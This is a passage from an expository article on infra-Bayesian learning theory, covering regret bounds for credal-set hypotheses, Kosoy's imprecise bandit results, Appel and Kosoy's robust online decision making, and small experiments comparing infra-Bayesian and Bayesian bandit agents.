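Regret again measures how much the agent loses by having to learn, but now it compares the agent's reward with a guaranteed value. The guaranteed value of a hypothesis M is the highest expected reward per round that a single action secures against every distribution M allows. Appel and Kosoy define the regret against M over T rounds as T times this value, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with M.

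Suppose an algorithm has low regret against every hypothesis in the class. In any environment that satisfies at least one of these hypotheses, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest guaranteed value among the true ones. The agent does not need to find out which hypotheses are true, or to model the parts of the environment that those hypotheses leave unspecified.

For example, suppose an agent gains 1 for guessing a bit correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing. The hypothesis that every second bit is 0 guarantees 0.5 per bit, because the agent can guess those bits and pass on the others. The hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0 guarantees only 0.25. If both are true, the agent is guaranteed about 0.5 per bit.

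The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will combine what it knows from different hypotheses. Suppose the odd-numbered bits are all 1, and a separate hypothesis covers that. An agent that combined the two hypotheses could earn a reward of 1 per bit, but each hypothesis alone guarantees only 0.5. The theorem guarantees more only if the class also contains a hypothesis that includes both facts.

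A worst-case learner, like a Bayesian, may be unable to achieve low regret on a class of hypotheses in which actions have irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two kinds of class for which low regret is possible. In one, every hypothesis is an infra-bandit, whose credal set depends only on the current action. In the other, which Kosoy analysed, every hypothesis has finitely many hidden states, and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever the environment does within the limits of the hypothesis.

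The proof for infra-bandits with finitely many actions is short. The agent usually plays the action with the best average reward so far, and tries the others more and more rarely. The environment may make a poor action look good for a while, but the agent switches once that action's average falls below what the best action guarantees. The agent's long-run average reward therefore cannot fall below the guaranteed value. This algorithm does not use the hypotheses, which only define the benchmark, but they become useful when there are too many actions to try.

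### A bound for imprecise bandits

Kosoy's thesis covers bandits with any number of arms, including infinitely many. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. A standard bandit model would need a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights, and the usual adversarial model would need waiting times to vary regularly with the settings.

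The main theorem applies under four conditions:

1. Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
2. The restriction consists of linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average 0.8". Inequalities are not allowed.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
4. The equations depend linearly on a finite list of unknown parameters.

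The agent must usually observe more than its reward, for example the number of trips on each road.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially, then picks again. If a hypothesis's guaranteed value is too high, the outcomes of playing its best arm correct the error.

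With Z unknown parameters and W equations, the regret over N rounds is at most of the order of

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with √N. The regret per round therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√N, and the number of arms does not appear. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters. S is the sine of an angle between the credal set and the boundary of the space of possible outcomes, and it is small when the set only grazes that boundary. For hypotheses that fix the probabilities of successive events, given the events before them, S is 1 and R is at most four times the number of events.

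If competing hypotheses are always clearly distinguishable, the regret grows only like a power of ln N. This means that whenever one hypothesis would lead the agent to an arm that is not optimal under another, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least a fixed distance apart.

Kosoy also proves that any bound of this type must depend on Z, R and S, though whether it must depend on W remains open. Kosoy further shows that in one family of problems with inequalities in place of equations, the regret must grow at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For D = 101 the exponent is 0.98, so the agent learns almost nothing useful in any realistic time. The algorithm must also be given N in advance, and the thesis does not address how much computation it needs.

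### Robust online decision making

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which classes of credal hypotheses allow an agent to learn. Their answer uses the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. For any estimate of how the environment behaves, there may be hypotheses that the agent's actions could barely distinguish from it. The coefficient measures how far the agent's reward may fall short of what those hypotheses guarantee, even if the agent chooses its actions as well as possible. An estimate that lies inside a hypothesis's credal set counts as a perfect match for that hypothesis.

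If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the allowed mismatch, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, an algorithm exists whose regret grows like T raised to a power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no such algorithm exists. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, so the exact rate is often unknown.

When hypotheses are sets of distributions, a forecast can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic, a problem that does not arise with single distributions. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that relies on it will keep getting less reward than it expects. Appel and Kosoy therefore build their forecasts with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis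 has a bettor that profits when the forecast falls outside its credal set, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast overestimates the reward. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which prevents any bettor from winning for long.

With a finite number N of hypotheses, the total squared error of the forecasts, relative to any true hypothesis, is at most ln(2N/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 19. A Bayesian with a million equally weighted hypotheses has a bound of 13.8 on its total log-loss, so allowing sets weakens the guarantee only a little here.

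For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows with Z instead of Z². Appel and Kosoy also cover tasks that proceed in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, where the environment may choose each transition and reward from an unknown credal set. Over T episodes the regret is at most of the order of

√(H² S³ A T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work had reached only T^(2/3). The result requires that, for at least one permitted behaviour of the environment, the expected reward still to come in an episode never exceeds 1. Each episode also starts afresh, so no mistake can do lasting harm.

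The agent can lose at most one unit of reward per episode, so the bound is informative only once it falls below that. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, H²S³A is 4 million, so this takes 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient and leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar rate.

### Experiments with worst-case agents

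In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues reported the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In the next experiment, the chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. Its expected reward per pull can fall at most 0.3 below that of the better arm, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall 0.5 below. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some therefore chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm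 2. Neither kind of agent learned anything in this experiment.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem with amounts of $1 and $10 and predictors of varying accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 percent and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start.

Only the last experiment required learning under this kind of uncertainty. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was which, but held the safe and risky worlds as a set, without weights. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior weight and either chose the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy")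 or used Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
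| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one that considered risk unlikely. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so this regret is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The agent learned which arm gave a reward more often but avoided it because it might be trapped, and so got less reward than it would have by choosing at random.

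The comparison depends heavily on the mistaken prior of 1 percent. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm, which is an average loss of 10 per pull. At that rate, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives rewards more often would avoid the trapped arm once its weight on the risky world exceeded 4 percent. Every agent's hypotheses also included the true world, so the experiment tests what happens when the prior weights are wrong, not when the truth is missing from the class.

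### Weak guarantees and excessive caution

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far pretty weak, although better than the classical ones. Its main objection is that an agent can have low regret against every hypothesis and still behave foolishly in an ordinary, harmless world.

Suppose an agent loses 3 points on each day of bad weather and 1 point each time it touches a hot stove. Each of its hypotheses gives a range for the daily chance of bad weather. The agent touches the stove once a day as long as good and bad weather have strictly alternated from the start, and never otherwise. If a hypothesis's range stays below 1, the alternation is very unlikely to last. If the range includes 1, the worst case is constant bad weather, in which the agent loses 3 points a day. Under alternating weather it would lose an average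 of only 2.5 points a day, including the point for touching the stove. The habit therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's regret under any hypothesis, even though the agent burns its hand every day if the weather really does alternate.

Diffractor and Vanessa point out that an agent in a world without an adversary does better than its guarantee. Here the agent's loss of 2.5 is below the guaranteed limit of 3, but it could have lost only 1.5.

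A more detailed hypothesis removes the problem. If the class includes "every second day has good weather", then in the worst case under that hypothesis a sensible agent loses 1.5 a day and one with the habit loses 2.5, so low regret rules the habit out. The hypothesis need not describe the weather completely. Suppose the weather is bad on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61 percent of days. The hypothesis that the weather is good on every day divisible by 4 or 9 still allows bad weather on 67 percent of days. An adversary would gain only about 0.18 a day by making the weather bad on all the days allowed, but 1 a day by tricking the agent, so a low-regret agent cannot have a habit that this pattern sets off. The essay describes this as the main hope of the theory, but says it is unclear how detailed the hypotheses must be for the real world.

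One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything the agent does not model. The essay argues that this fails because the average must be taken over some period. If runs of good and bad weather keep getting longer, they eventually break any limit on the average over a fixed number of days. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would avoid this, but the agent might then have to spend much of its life testing it.

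Excessive caution comes from which possibilities the designer puts in a single set. In the trap experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent could have held "safe" and "risky" as two separate hypotheses with prior weights. It would then have made the same choices as the greedy Bayesian, with low regret in safe worlds, but those choices would also have depended on the weights. Kosoy's theory allows both treatments, with sets recommended for whatever the agent cannot hope to predict. For learning from recorded data, *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set of distributions from several training datasets, so that the set is wider when past data have varied more.
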